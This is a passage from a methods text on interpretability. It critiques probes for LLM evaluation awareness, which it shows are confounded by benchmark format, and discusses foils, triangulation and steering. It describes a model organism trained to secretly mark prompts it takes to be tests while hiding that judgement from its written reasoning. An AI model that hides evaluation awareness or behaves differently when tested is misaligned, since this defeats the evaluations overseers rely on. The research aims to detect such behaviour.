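*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates the two properties in Llama-3.1-8B. The study starts with the usual contrast between benchmark questions, here from three benchmarks, and the opening messages of ShareGPT chatbot conversations. Devbunova sampled the messages to match the questions in length and used 1,076 prompts on each side.

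Another language model then rewrote suitable real requests from ShareGPT in the layout of a test, as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without labeling them as tests. For the remaining combination, test material in a casual format, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue.

Devbunova then trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations at the last token. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. The crossed probe learned from all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

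| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe sorted all four groups by format. Formal language was not the cause, because the probe classified almost none of the ShareGPT messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone but kept their free form. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites at first included answers, which partly hid the effect of format. Removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites classified as evaluation from 55–70 percent to 94–95 percent.

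The parallelogram used earlier for harm and refusal explains the pattern. Let an evaluation context add *e* to the average activation and benchmark format add *g*, with the two perpendicular. The usual contrast gives the diagonal *e* + *g*. If a probe draws its boundary halfway along that diagonal, the longer of the two vectors determines how it classifies the mixed groups. The results fit a *g* longer than *e*. Averaging the two evaluation groups and subtracting the average of the two deployment groups cancels *g* and leaves *e*. (Devbunova's probes used logistic regression rather than differences of means, but the same confound affects both.)

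### Why more chat logs would not have revealed the fault

Suppose Devbunova had instead added five more chat logs as foils. None of them has benchmark format, so the directions would differ in subject or style, but all would still contain *g*. Adding more benchmarks as targets would not have helped either, because they would have had the same layout. Probes trained on one benchmark and chat log would probably have transferred well to the others, which would have looked like evidence of a general concept.

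The usual contrast measures only the sum *e* + *g*, no matter how many datasets it includes. One foil of rewritten messages is enough to separate the two effects. Subtracting the rewritten messages from the benchmark questions gives *e*, and subtracting the ordinary messages from the rewritten ones gives *g*. The fourth group tests whether the two effects are additive.

The crossed probe's success is weaker evidence than the standard probe's failure. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and both evaluation groups come from benchmarks, so the probe could have learned to distinguish the sources. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue contains little to suggest a test, yet the probe classified every such line as evaluation. It also classified none of 920 mostly free-form prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation. Llama may not recognize those prompts as tests, but then it is hard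 to see why it would recognize the MuTual lines.

Devbunova tested the crossed probe on new prompts from the same four groups. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate any two of four distinct clusters from the other two, even if the grouping has no meaning. A stricter test would train the probe on prompts in one format and evaluate it on prompts in the other, with new sources on both sides.

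Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had 32 open models classify the prompts in the crossed data. The best AUROC was only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491 on the crossed data, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the internal representation persists when the format changes. They trained a probe on questions about whether a model is under its developers' oversight, then tested it on rewritten versions. Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher. But the rewrites added the same text, such as a request to answer in a particular format, to both evaluation and deployment prompts, so any irrelevant difference the probe may have used was still there. To break a confound, a rewrite has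 to change only one of the two sets of prompts, as Devbunova's did.

### Four contrasts that state the setting in words

Researchers can avoid relying on benchmark layout by telling the model what its situation is. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested four contrasts of this kind in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A model organism is a model trained to have a known property, so that researchers can check whether their methods find it. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluation in its written reasoning. They could then label each prompt by whether the answer contained the sign.

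The sign does depend on whether the model thinks it is being evaluated. When the model was told in the system prompt that it was not being evaluated, the sign appeared in fewer than 1 percent of answers on every dataset. When it was told that it was being evaluated, the rate on the safety benchmark HarmBench rose from 5.0 to 94.3 percent.

The researchers built ten probes on the original model, which had never learned the sign's meaning. Four are differences in mean activations between statements such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The other six come from the original model's reasoning. Their target sets hold activations from just before the first remark that a question looks like a test, that someone intends to evaluate the model, or either, depending on the probe. Their foils hold activations from before sentences of similar length and format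 in reasoning with no such remark.

The table shows how well each probe predicted the sign from the activation just before the model began to reason. The scores are median AUROCs over four datasets.

| Source of the probe | Difference of means | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen pairs of statements, from Hua and colleagues | 0.485 | – |
| Four of those sixteen pairs | 0.553 | – |
| One pair from Anthropic | 0.555 | – |
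| One pair by Donnelly and colleagues | 0.445 | – |
| Remarks about test questions | 0.642 | 0.477 |
| Remarks about intent to evaluate | 0.519 | 0.542 |
| Remarks of either kind | 0.661 | 0.635 |

All four stated contrasts fail to detect the sign. Their directions could still differ, since perpendicular directions can be equally uninformative. High cosines between the directions would not mean much, because two of the contrasts share four pairs and the setting is stated in words in all four.

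The best of the other probes scored 0.794 on WildChat, a set of real user conversations, but close to 0.5 on two datasets designed to elicit evaluation awareness. None of the ten probes clearly beat chance overall. Donnelly and colleagues also tested 12 directions unrelated to evaluation, choosing layers in the same way, and the 95th percentile of those scores was 0.692. Across all eleven token positions, 8 of the 110 probe scores exceeded the corresponding 95th percentile, compared with the five or six expected at a 5 percent rate.

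Steering worked better than detection. In preliminary tests at each direction's best setting, the four stated directions lowered the rate of the sign on a set of test questions from 98.2 percent to between 76.0 and 84.0 percent. Steering the opposite way raised the rate on user conversations from 4.4 percent to between 17.5 and 23.6 percent. This is plausibly because the stated contrasts capture being told about a test, so adding such a direction may act like the system prompt, which also changes the sign's rate. But the model mostly has to infer from the question whether it is being tested, and that inference may be represented differently in the activations.

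The planted behavior is also confounded with prompt format. The researchers trained it using benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and user conversations as examples of deployment. The model then put the sign on 99.7 percent of its answers to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU but on only 2.6 percent of its answers to plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT. For any given prompt, the sign was more common if the original model had remarked on a test-like question, but slightly less common if it had remarked on an intent to evaluate. A probe that detected the sign perfectly might mainly detect exam questions.

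The same sixteen pairs of statements appeared to work much better in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), where directions from them separated evaluation from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models tested. But the evaluation prompts came from benchmarks and the deployment prompts from WildChat, so differences between the datasets could have produced the separation. Donnelly and colleagues compared prompts within one dataset at a time, where such differences are smaller, and the sixteen-pair direction scored between 0.44 and 0.50 on three of the four datasets. It reached 0.931 on the fourth, a set of reasoning problems called BBH, but the prompt's opening word ("Answer" or "Make") predicts the sign even better there, at 0.973.

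Heidari and colleagues also compared the direction at successive training stages in two Olmo models. The directions from all stages after the first round of instruction training had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. The researchers used the same sixteen pairs each time, so this agreement shows that each model's response to those pairs had stabilized. It isn't evidence that the direction represents being tested, because any confound in the pairs was present at every stage.

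### What correlations across models can show

If all these measures captured one ability, models that scored high on one should score high on the others. Nayan and colleagues tested this with six measures across 37 open models from seven families. The measures included how well a model recognizes evaluation transcripts, how well it does so on the crossed data, how well a probe predicts the context from the model's activations, and how much the model's compliance with harmful requests changes when the prompt presents them as hypothetical, real or graded.

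Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognizing evaluation transcripts changed their compliance less when the framing changed (ρ = −0.79), and the correlation was nearly the same after controlling for model size. Transcript recognition correlated only weakly with performance on the crossed data (−0.18) and with the probe score (−0.11). Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related capacities.

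Each correlation uses data from 32 to 36 models and has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the other 14 correlations may not all be zero. The −0.18 correlation has a rough 95 percent interval of −0.5 to 0.2, which rules out the strong positive correlation expected between two good measures of the same ability. But the crossed data may not yield a good measure. One model scored 0.329 on it, which means it tended to rank the prompts in the wrong order, and scores that run from reversed to correct order don't rank models by how much they notice.

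Correlations across models also depend on how much the models differ, so a mechanism can matter a great deal within each model and still produce only a weak correlation. Suppose every model has a single evaluation signal of strength *s*, and two measures each equal *s* plus a separate, unrelated influence, such as a tendency to answer yes. If *s* has a variance of 1 across models and each unrelated influence has a variance of 9, the correlation between the measures is only 1/10. Yet removing the signal from any one model would lower both measures by *s*.

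Two measures can also correlate strongly while depending on separate mechanisms. If both also depend on general ability, and general ability contributes nine times as much variance as either mechanism, their correlation will be 0.9. Low correlations across models show that one score cannot stand in for another when comparing models, which matters for anyone who reports a single number for evaluation awareness, but they do not show how many mechanisms any one model has.

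Evidence about one model has to come from varying its prompts or changing its activations. Heidari and colleagues varied the prompts and compared the probe's score with how openly the model's reply mentioned being tested. The absolute correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer. However, at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies received the lowest possible score for such mentions, so there was little variation to predict.

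Nayan and colleagues did the second in Llama-3.1-8B by adding an evaluation direction at three layers. The model's AUROC on transcripts fell from 0.676 to 0.552, and the success rate of harmful requests rose by 7.5 percentage points. A random direction changed both by much less. So one direction affected both measures, regardless of how they correlate across models. With the sign reversed, however, the random direction lowered the AUROC to 0.608, almost as far as the evaluation direction did (0.601), which makes the control less reassuring.

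### When correctness and preference come apart

A confound can also come from the probabilities the model assigns to answers. A capable model usually gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, so subtracting wrong answers from correct ones also subtracts unlikely answers from likely ones. Every set of wrong answers has this flaw if the model tends to answer correctly. In the sycophancy experiments of Vennemeyer and colleagues, for instance, the model could already answer all the questions correctly, so the "truth" signal could partly reflect which answers the model was likely to give.

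Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that directions for correctness, safety and social bias in question answering mainly follow these preferences. They group together all the replies that give the same answer and call the group an answer basin. Its mass is the total probability of those replies:

$$m_q(a) = P(\text{the reply to question } q \text{ gives answer } a)$$

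To separate correctness from mass, the researchers trained one probe on "aligned" questions, where the model preferred the correct answer, and another on "conflict" questions, where it preferred a wrong one. Both probes were trained with the correct answer labeled positive. The researchers compared them with a baseline that picks the answer whose words have the highest average probability under the model. Across four models and three datasets, the aligned probe always beat this baseline and the conflict probe always did worse.

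They then trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labeled only by which one the model preferred. On new four-choice science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the baseline and 25 percent for random guessing. A probe can therefore appear to detect correctness without having been trained on a correct answer.

Differences of means showed the same dependence. For each kind of question, Yu and colleagues subtracted wrong from correct and averaged the result over 80 pairs. In two-dimensional plots, the aligned and conflict directions were nearly opposite, although both were calculated as correct minus wrong. In a separate steering experiment on Gemma-3-4B, they kept one direction fixed and changed the questions. Adding it gave more help to whichever answer the model already preferred, correct or wrong.

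The plots may exaggerate the reversal. If *t* is a signal for correctness and *p* is a signal for preference, the aligned direction is *t* + *p* and the conflict direction is *t* − *p*, just like the truth directions from affirmative and negated statements. Yu and colleagues chose the plotted dimensions with principal component analysis on both sets of differences together. This analysis normally centers the data, which would remove *t* and leave a plot that mainly shows *p*. The cosine between the two directions in the full space would indicate how much *t* remains. The conflict questions are also likely to be harder, much as refused requests differ in content from answered ones.

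The effect was weaker when models wrote out solutions to math problems. In Qwen2.5-3B, the aligned probe chose a correct solution for 78.7 percent of 188 test questions and the conflict probe did so for 70.7 percent, a difference of 15 questions. Preference may therefore explain less of these directions in open-ended answers than in multiple choice.

### Choosing foils that break different confounds

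These cases suggest choosing foils by listing the properties that might explain the direction, then giving each foil a different one that only the target set had. For evaluation awareness and correctness, such a list might look like this.

| Suspected confound | Foil that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Real requests in the same layout |
| Subject and source of the questions | The same questions from a user who wants help with them |
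| Words such as "test" and "evaluation" | Requests from users about exams or product tests |
| The model's preference for correct answers | Wrong answers that the model prefers |

To see what each foil contributes, suppose the behavior adds a vector of length 1 to the target set, layout adds one of length 3, and source adds one of length 2, with all three perpendicular to each other.

| Foil | What the direction contains | Cosine with the behavior |
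|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, from one log or ten | Behavior, layout, source | 0.27 |
| Chat in benchmark layout | Behavior, source | 0.45 |
| Benchmark questions in casual form | Behavior, layout | 0.32 |
| Questions from the same source in benchmark layout, asked by real users | Behavior | 1.00 |

The last foil is the best but may be hard to find. Averaging the directions from the second and third foils is a poor substitute, because half of each confound remains and the cosine is only 0.49. If the effects simply add, it is better to sum those two directions, unscaled, and subtract the direction from ordinary chat, which cancels both layout and source. The two chat foils also give the layout vector without any target examples, and its length shows how much of the original direction could be due to layout.

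This rule covers only confounds someone has thought of. To look for others, researchers can search a large collection of ordinary text for the passages that score highest on the direction. If these passages share a property unrelated to the behavior, the next foil should have it too.

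## When does agreement or divergence show that a behavior is one thing or several?

Foils that remove different confounds make directions easier to interpret, but researchers still have to decide what to conclude when the directions agree or diverge. Psychologists, statisticians, neuroscientists and philosophers face the same problem when they combine several imperfect comparisons, and their work helps identify the assumptions behind each conclusion.

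### Three senses of "one thing"

Someone who says that refusal is one thing could mean any of the following:

- One direction: refused requests of every kind differ from their foils along the same direction.
- One effect: intervening on any of the refusal directions changes the model's behavior in the same way.
- One mechanism: the same internal process produces every refusal.

Whether a behavior is one thing or several depends on the mechanisms behind it, but researchers measure angles between directions and the effects of interventions, which can give a different answer. For example, a model might have one detector for weapons and another for requests for medical advice, both of which add the same vector to the activations, and later layers might turn that vector into a refusal. Refusal would then have one direction, and ablating it would stop both kinds of refusal, but fine-tuning could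 disable either detector without disabling the other. Conversely, a single mechanism can have several directions if later layers encode its signal differently from earlier ones.

### The argument from agreement

Suppose several foils give nearly the same refusal direction. An argument from this to a single mechanism needs premises like these:

1. The directions agree more closely than noise and the shared target set would make them.
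2. The foils' flaws are independent of one another, so they would not all produce the same direction.
3. The behavior is the only thing that the target texts share and all the foils lack.
4. Whatever distinguishes the average target text distinguishes each of them.
5. The direction helps cause the behavior.

The conclusion is that one mechanism produces the behavior throughout the target set. Nulls and split halves can test the claim of close agreement, and steering and ablation can test the causal claim. The three premises between these two claims need more attention.

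### Are the foils' flaws independent?

Triangulation means using several methods to check that a finding is not an artifact of any one of them. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, argue that agreement between methods justifies more confidence in a phenomenon if an error in one method does not make the same error more likely in the others. Otherwise, the methods could agree because they share a bias.

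Whether two methods are independent also depends on what they are used to measure. Kuorikoski and Marchionni give the example of two brain-imaging techniques, one that tracks blood oxygen and one that tracks the currents neurons produce. The techniques are fairly independent as measures of which brain area is active, but not as measures of what the brain is doing, because for that both rely on the same assumptions about which area does what. Similarly, two chat logs may be independent for checking whether a direction reflects the subjects common in one log, but not for checking whether it reflects benchmark layout, which both logs lack. A later paper, *Evidential Variety and Mixed-Methods Research in Social Science* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni 2023), argues that variety of evidence matters, not variety of data or methods.

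If every comparison uses the same target texts, the errors cannot be fully independent, because every direction includes whatever is peculiar to those texts, such as their layout. Independent errors require new target texts as well as new foils.

Methods that look very different can also produce the same error. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes the mesosome, a structure that biologists of the 1950s and 1960s believed they had discovered inside bacteria. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, after preserving the cells in several ways, and apparently in living bacteria too. New preservation methods later helped convince most scientists that it was an artifact. A result is called robust when independent methods agree on it, and Stegenga and Menon call false agreement of this kind "pseudorobustness", a term they trace to the philosopher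 William Wimsatt's 1981 work on robustness.

They distinguish methods that rely on different materials or theories from methods whose results are statistically independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Statistical independence guarantees that each agreeing result adds support, but using different materials or theories does not. For example, suppose each foil's direction matches a reference direction with probability 0.9 if refusal has one mechanism and 0.3 if it has several. One match then triples the odds of a single mechanism. If the foils' errors are independent, five matches multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243.

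Now suppose that, if there are several mechanisms, a shared flaw makes either all five directions match (with probability 0.3) or none. Five matches then multiply the odds of a common mechanism by 0.9⁵/0.3, or about 2, which is less than the factor of 3 from a single match. Perfect agreement is a little suspicious here because a real common mechanism would occasionally fail to show up against one of the foils, while the shared flaw produces all five matches or none. Stegenga and Menon show more generally that several results based on different materials or theories can together support a hypothesis less than one of them does alone. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier find further exceptions and conclude that "more varied evidence is stronger evidence" is at best a rule of thumb.

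A second foil is most useful when it addresses a particular suspicion. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they cannot assign treatment at random, and they sometimes compare treated patients with two untreated groups. Rosenbaum (1987), in *The Role of a Second Control Group in an Observational Study*, explains that the second group tests whether adjusting for the known differences between patients is enough. If it is, both control groups should lead to the same estimate. How much the test reveals depends on what researchers know about the biases they suspect, and in the worst case it reveals little. For directions, a clear difference between two matched foils shows that at least one is badly matched, but agreement might mean only that both have the same bias.

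Rosenbaum finds that, in the best case, two control groups can put bounds on an effect even when adjustment fails. Two foils can do something similar. If the refused requests have an average danger of 4 and the foils average 0 and 6, the two resulting directions have danger components of +4 and −2, so a direction with no danger component lies between them. Mixing one-third of the first foil with two-thirds of the second would give that direction, because the mixture's average danger would be 4, the same as that of the refused requests.

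A seemingly easier way to make a second foil is to stop matching an irrelevant property, such as length, in the hope of diluting unnoticed biases. Pimentel, Small and Rosenbaum, in *Constructed Second Control Groups and Attenuation of Unmeasured Biases*, prove that this can work to a limited degree, but only under conditions they consider "often dubious, more often implausible".

### Is the common property the behavior?

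Agreement between directions does not show what they have in common. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, addressed this problem in psychological testing. They required independent measures of one trait to agree with each other (convergent validity) and to agree less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). Because every score reflects both the trait and the method, they recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

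In one of their examples, people's attitudes toward their fathers and their bosses had a correlation of 0.64 when both were measured by interview. The interview method itself probably produced much of this similarity, because attitudes toward bosses measured by interview had a correlation of −0.10 with the same attitudes measured by a checklist. The 0.64 correlation is therefore weak evidence of a general attitude toward authority.

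The same design works for directions. Suppose a researcher computes a refusal direction and a sycophancy direction from each of two datasets, and that each direction is the sum of a vector for its behavior, a vector for an irrelevant difference specific to its dataset, and a vector for a flaw that both datasets share. All these vectors are perpendicular to each other, and the behavior and dataset-specific vectors have length 1.

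| Directions compared | No shared flaw | Flaw of length 1 | Flaw of length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behavior, different datasets | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Different behaviors, same dataset | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Different behaviors, different datasets | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The last row shows that the flaw causes the cosine between refusal directions to rise from 0.50 to 0.91. A researcher who computed only those directions might take the rise as stronger evidence that the behavior is one thing. The part specific to the behavior, which is the first row minus the last, falls from 0.50 to 0.09. Campbell and Fiske similarly suggest that in practice researchers can often hope only to show that measures of one trait agree more than their shared methods would explain.

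The choice of comparison behavior also matters. Campbell and Fiske note that no study can distinguish a trait from every other trait, and that a test of social poise should be distinguished from leadership as well as from a remote trait such as aesthetic interests. Recognizing harm is a much better comparison for refusal than a remote behavior such as positive sentiment.

### Does the average describe every case?

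A difference of means can hide two mechanisms within the target set. If half the refused requests have the activation (4, 0) and half have (0, 4), their average is (2, 2). Foils that average close to (0, 0) all give nearly the same direction, even though no single refusal's activation lies in that direction. Changing the foil can't reveal this because it doesn't change the target set's average. Splitting the target set into the two halves would give two nearly perpendicular directions.

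Brain researchers have a design that varies both sides of the contrast. In ordinary cognitive subtraction, they choose two tasks that should differ only in the process of interest and subtract brain activity during one from activity during the other. Price and Friston's *Cognitive Conjunction* (1997) instead uses several pairs of tasks and identifies the areas that all the subtractions have in common. The two tasks in a pair can differ in other ways, as long as the process of interest is the only difference common to all the pairs. Price and Friston looked for areas involved in retrieving the sounds of words and found four that were active whether people named words, objects, letters or colors.

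For refusal, this would mean comparing refused and answered weapons questions, then doing the same for medical questions and other topics. A component shared by the directions from all these comparisons is good evidence of a common refusal signal, provided nothing else differs in the same way across all the pairs. If the model always refuses the more dangerous question, the directions would also share a component that represents danger.

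A common component must appear in every comparison, not just on average. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, found that brain researchers often concluded that every comparison had an effect from a test that could show only that at least one did. To conclude that all of them do, each must be significant by itself. For example, if ablating a direction reduces four kinds of refusal by 60 percentage points each and leaves a fifth unchanged, the average reduction is 48 points, but the fifth kind does not seem to depend on that direction.

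Nichols and colleagues also show that this rule holds when the comparisons share a control. Researchers can therefore still test each direction separately, although the shared control raises the cosines between the directions.

### The argument from divergence

The opposite argument is that the behavior has several mechanisms, because the directions differ by more than noise, the contrasts test for the same thing, and a single mechanism would have produced a single direction.

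If the target set is fixed, the argument fails immediately, because the difference between the unscaled directions then comes entirely from the foils.

The earlier example of the famine in India showed that comparing a single event with two foils can identify different causes. *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) gives a medical example. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he developed a certain form of paralysis when Jones, who did not have syphilis, did not. It does not explain why Smith developed the paralysis when Doe, who also had untreated syphilis, did not.

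Lipton also shows how varying the foil can help locate a cause. In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that almost all the cases of childbed fever in his hospital came from one of its two maternity wards. This ruled out causes that did not differ between the wards. He suspected medical students, who came straight from autopsies and examined women only in the first ward. When he had them disinfect their hands, the fever in that ward declined. One cause therefore explained two contrasts, one between the wards and one within the first ward before and after disinfection. The inference requires a cause that is present on one side of each contrast and absent on the other, and no other candidate cause that fits both contrasts equally well. The second contrast helped because permanent differences between the wards could not explain a change within one ward.

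Divergence is more informative when the target sets differ as well, but it can still be ambiguous. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two measures of one trait disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not "a functional unity". For directions, measuring the reliability of each and testing it on the other's data can help rule out the first two. It also helps to look for unexpected matches. For instance, if the over-refusal direction has a high cosine with a direction for alarming vocabulary, it could be measuring vocabulary.

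Two contrasts that both isolate refusing can still give different directions if refusing interacts with harm. Brain researchers use the term "pure insertion" for the assumption that there is no such interaction, so adding one process leaves the others unchanged. *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* (Price, Moore and Friston, 1997) recommends a factorial design, which crosses the processes to measure the interaction directly. The four groups HR, HC, BR and BC form such a design, and its interaction is HR − HC − BR + BC.

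A single refusal mechanism could produce a large interaction, rather than two, if it added a warning only when refusing harmful requests. Like any failed parallelogram test, a large interaction rules out only a single fixed vector for refusing.

### Combining angles with effects

Angles and effects can combine in four ways. Each combination could come from one mechanism or from several, so the table includes a further test for each.

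| Angles | Effects | If there is one mechanism | If there are several | A test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Both directions act on it | Several mechanisms write the same signal | Disable one suspected source and see which cases change |
| Similar | Different | Its response depends on the small part in which the directions differ | The differing parts act on separate mechanisms | Steer with the common part and the difference separately |
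| Different | Similar | Both directions overlap with its signal, or later layers merge them | Separate routes lead to the same behavior | Ablate each direction and trace its effect through later layers |
| Different | Different | One direction is mostly noise or a confound | Each direction acts on its own mechanism | Check whether ablating each direction stops only its own cases |

Two nearly identical directions will almost always have nearly identical effects, so steering with the second adds little evidence about whether the behavior is one thing or several.

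Two directions with a high cosine similarity can have opposite effects on a behavior. The directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but if the behavior depends only on the second number, one promotes it and the other suppresses it. Perpendicular directions can also have the same effect, for example when several of them each overlap with a single refusal signal.

Similar effects must also be specific to count as evidence that two directions act on the same mechanism. In the refusal experiments, effects reached a ceiling at high strength, which hid differences between directions. Two directions that have no effect also produce similar results, but that similarity is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

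Directions that differ in both angle and effect are the best evidence for several mechanisms, especially if ablating each one stops the behavior in one kind of case but not the other. Even then, the mechanisms may be separate only up to a point, since independently represented signals can feed into the same final decision.

### When alignment did not predict an effect

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* shows how hard these combinations can be to identify in practice. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning, and the researchers tried to make them mention the cue more often.

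They computed directions for this behavior from three question sets, BBH, GPQA and MMLU. For each question set, the targets were replies that mentioned the cue, and the foils were replies that did not. Directions from different question sets therefore shared no examples, and their cosines would be near zero without a real overlap.

Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. Steering with the professor cue raised the share of replies that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the effect was near zero on MMLU and BBH and 5 points on GPQA, or about seven questions out of 136, even though the model's directions had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that moderate alignment between directions does not by itself predict successful steering.

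The range of 0.30 to 0.64 includes cosines with a direction computed from all three question sets together, which shares examples with the others. The cosines between the three separate directions are 0.33, 0.42 and 0.46. These are far above what random directions would give (standard deviation about 0.02), so the overlap is probably real.

But the overlap may have little to do with the process that makes a model disclose a cue. The target replies all discuss the professor's opinion, and the researchers averaged activations over the whole reply. The directions could therefore align across question sets partly because they reflect that the professor was mentioned, not what caused the mention. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen's directions showed no consistent alignment when the cue changed and the question set stayed the same. However, the researchers took those directions from layers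 as far apart as 4 and 25, which could also have lowered the cosine similarities.

The failure to steer is also inconclusive, because Qwen's directions might work at other layers or at strengths greater than those tested. The researchers chose each layer with a probe that fit its training data perfectly but did only modestly better than chance on new GPQA questions.

Nguyen and colleagues also report the opposite case, in which different directions had similar effects. They found two more directions by optimization, adjusting a vector until the steered model was likely to write a chosen text. In every model, these had cosines within 0.04 of zero with the difference-of-means directions, and the researchers describe their effects as comparable. In Gemma-3 12B, however, they measured these cosines on GPQA, where the difference-of-means direction had an effect of 6 points with a margin of 9.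 Directions that do almost nothing have comparable effects whatever their angles. On MMLU, all four construction methods produced large effects of 24 to 28 points, so the cosines between those four directions would be a much better test.

Gemma's BBH direction had a cosine of only 0.04 with its MMLU direction, but the BBH direction still increased mentions of the cue on MMLU. The BBH direction comes from layer 3 and the MMLU direction from layer 10, so the layers in between may turn the first into the second. This could be tested by adding the BBH direction at layer 3 and comparing the resulting change at layer 10 with the MMLU direction.

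The study's best evidence that the behavior is one thing is that a direction's effect depended mainly on the questions it was used on. Across question sets, its effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the direction built for those questions, but only 0.22 with its own effect on the questions it came from. The first correlation fell to 0.75 when the researchers measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, partly because smaller samples are noisier.

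In Gemma on MMLU, steering also cut the share of cue-following answers that didn't mention the cue from 31 to 5 percent, while the model chose the cued answer about as often as before. Steering therefore seems to change disclosure more than reliance on the cue. This supports one effect across several directions in one model, but it leaves open whether one mechanism is responsible. The study covers only one behavior, so it also lacks the kind of discriminant comparison Campbell and Fiske recommended.

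### Do mechanisms or purposes decide where to split a behavior?

Even if we knew everything about how a model works, we might still not know whether to call refusal one thing. In the imaginary model whose two detectors add the same vector, we could count either one mechanism or two.

One view is that researchers should classify behaviors by the mechanisms that produce them. People group cases together so that what they learn about some will hold for the rest, and this is reliable when the same mechanism produces them all. If fine-tuning disables a detector specific to weapons requests, the result does not predict how the model will treat requests for medical advice. On this view, researchers should treat refusals produced by different mechanisms as separate behaviors, even if everyday language has a single word for them.

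The opposing view is that mechanisms have no natural boundaries, so the right level of detail depends on the purpose. No two refusals involve exactly the same activity when described in enough detail, but a broad enough description would group refusals with every other reply, since all replies pass through the same final layers. An engineer who wants fewer refusals of medical questions has to treat the two detectors separately, while one who wants to monitor all refusals can treat the vector they share as a single mechanism.

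Campbell and Fiske give some support to the second view. They hold that the distinction between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A tendency to agree with any statement is a nuisance in most questionnaires, but it is the trait that someone studying acquiescence wants to measure. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of their framework, lists the ambiguity of this distinction among the problems with the framework's later statistical versions.

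Researchers' purposes determine which traits they test for, but the correlations may not support those traits. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed data from tests of social intelligence and mental alertness, each of which had parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. When they treated the three parts of the social intelligence test as measures of one trait, the parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, less than they did with different parts of the other test. The data therefore did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. Campbell and Fiske then treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and the two tests as methods of measuring them. Comprehension and vocabulary now showed some validity, but memory did not.

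The same holds for the disagreement over whether a false answer in role-play counts as deception. Researchers can choose either definition to suit their purpose, but the cases it covers may not share a mechanism.
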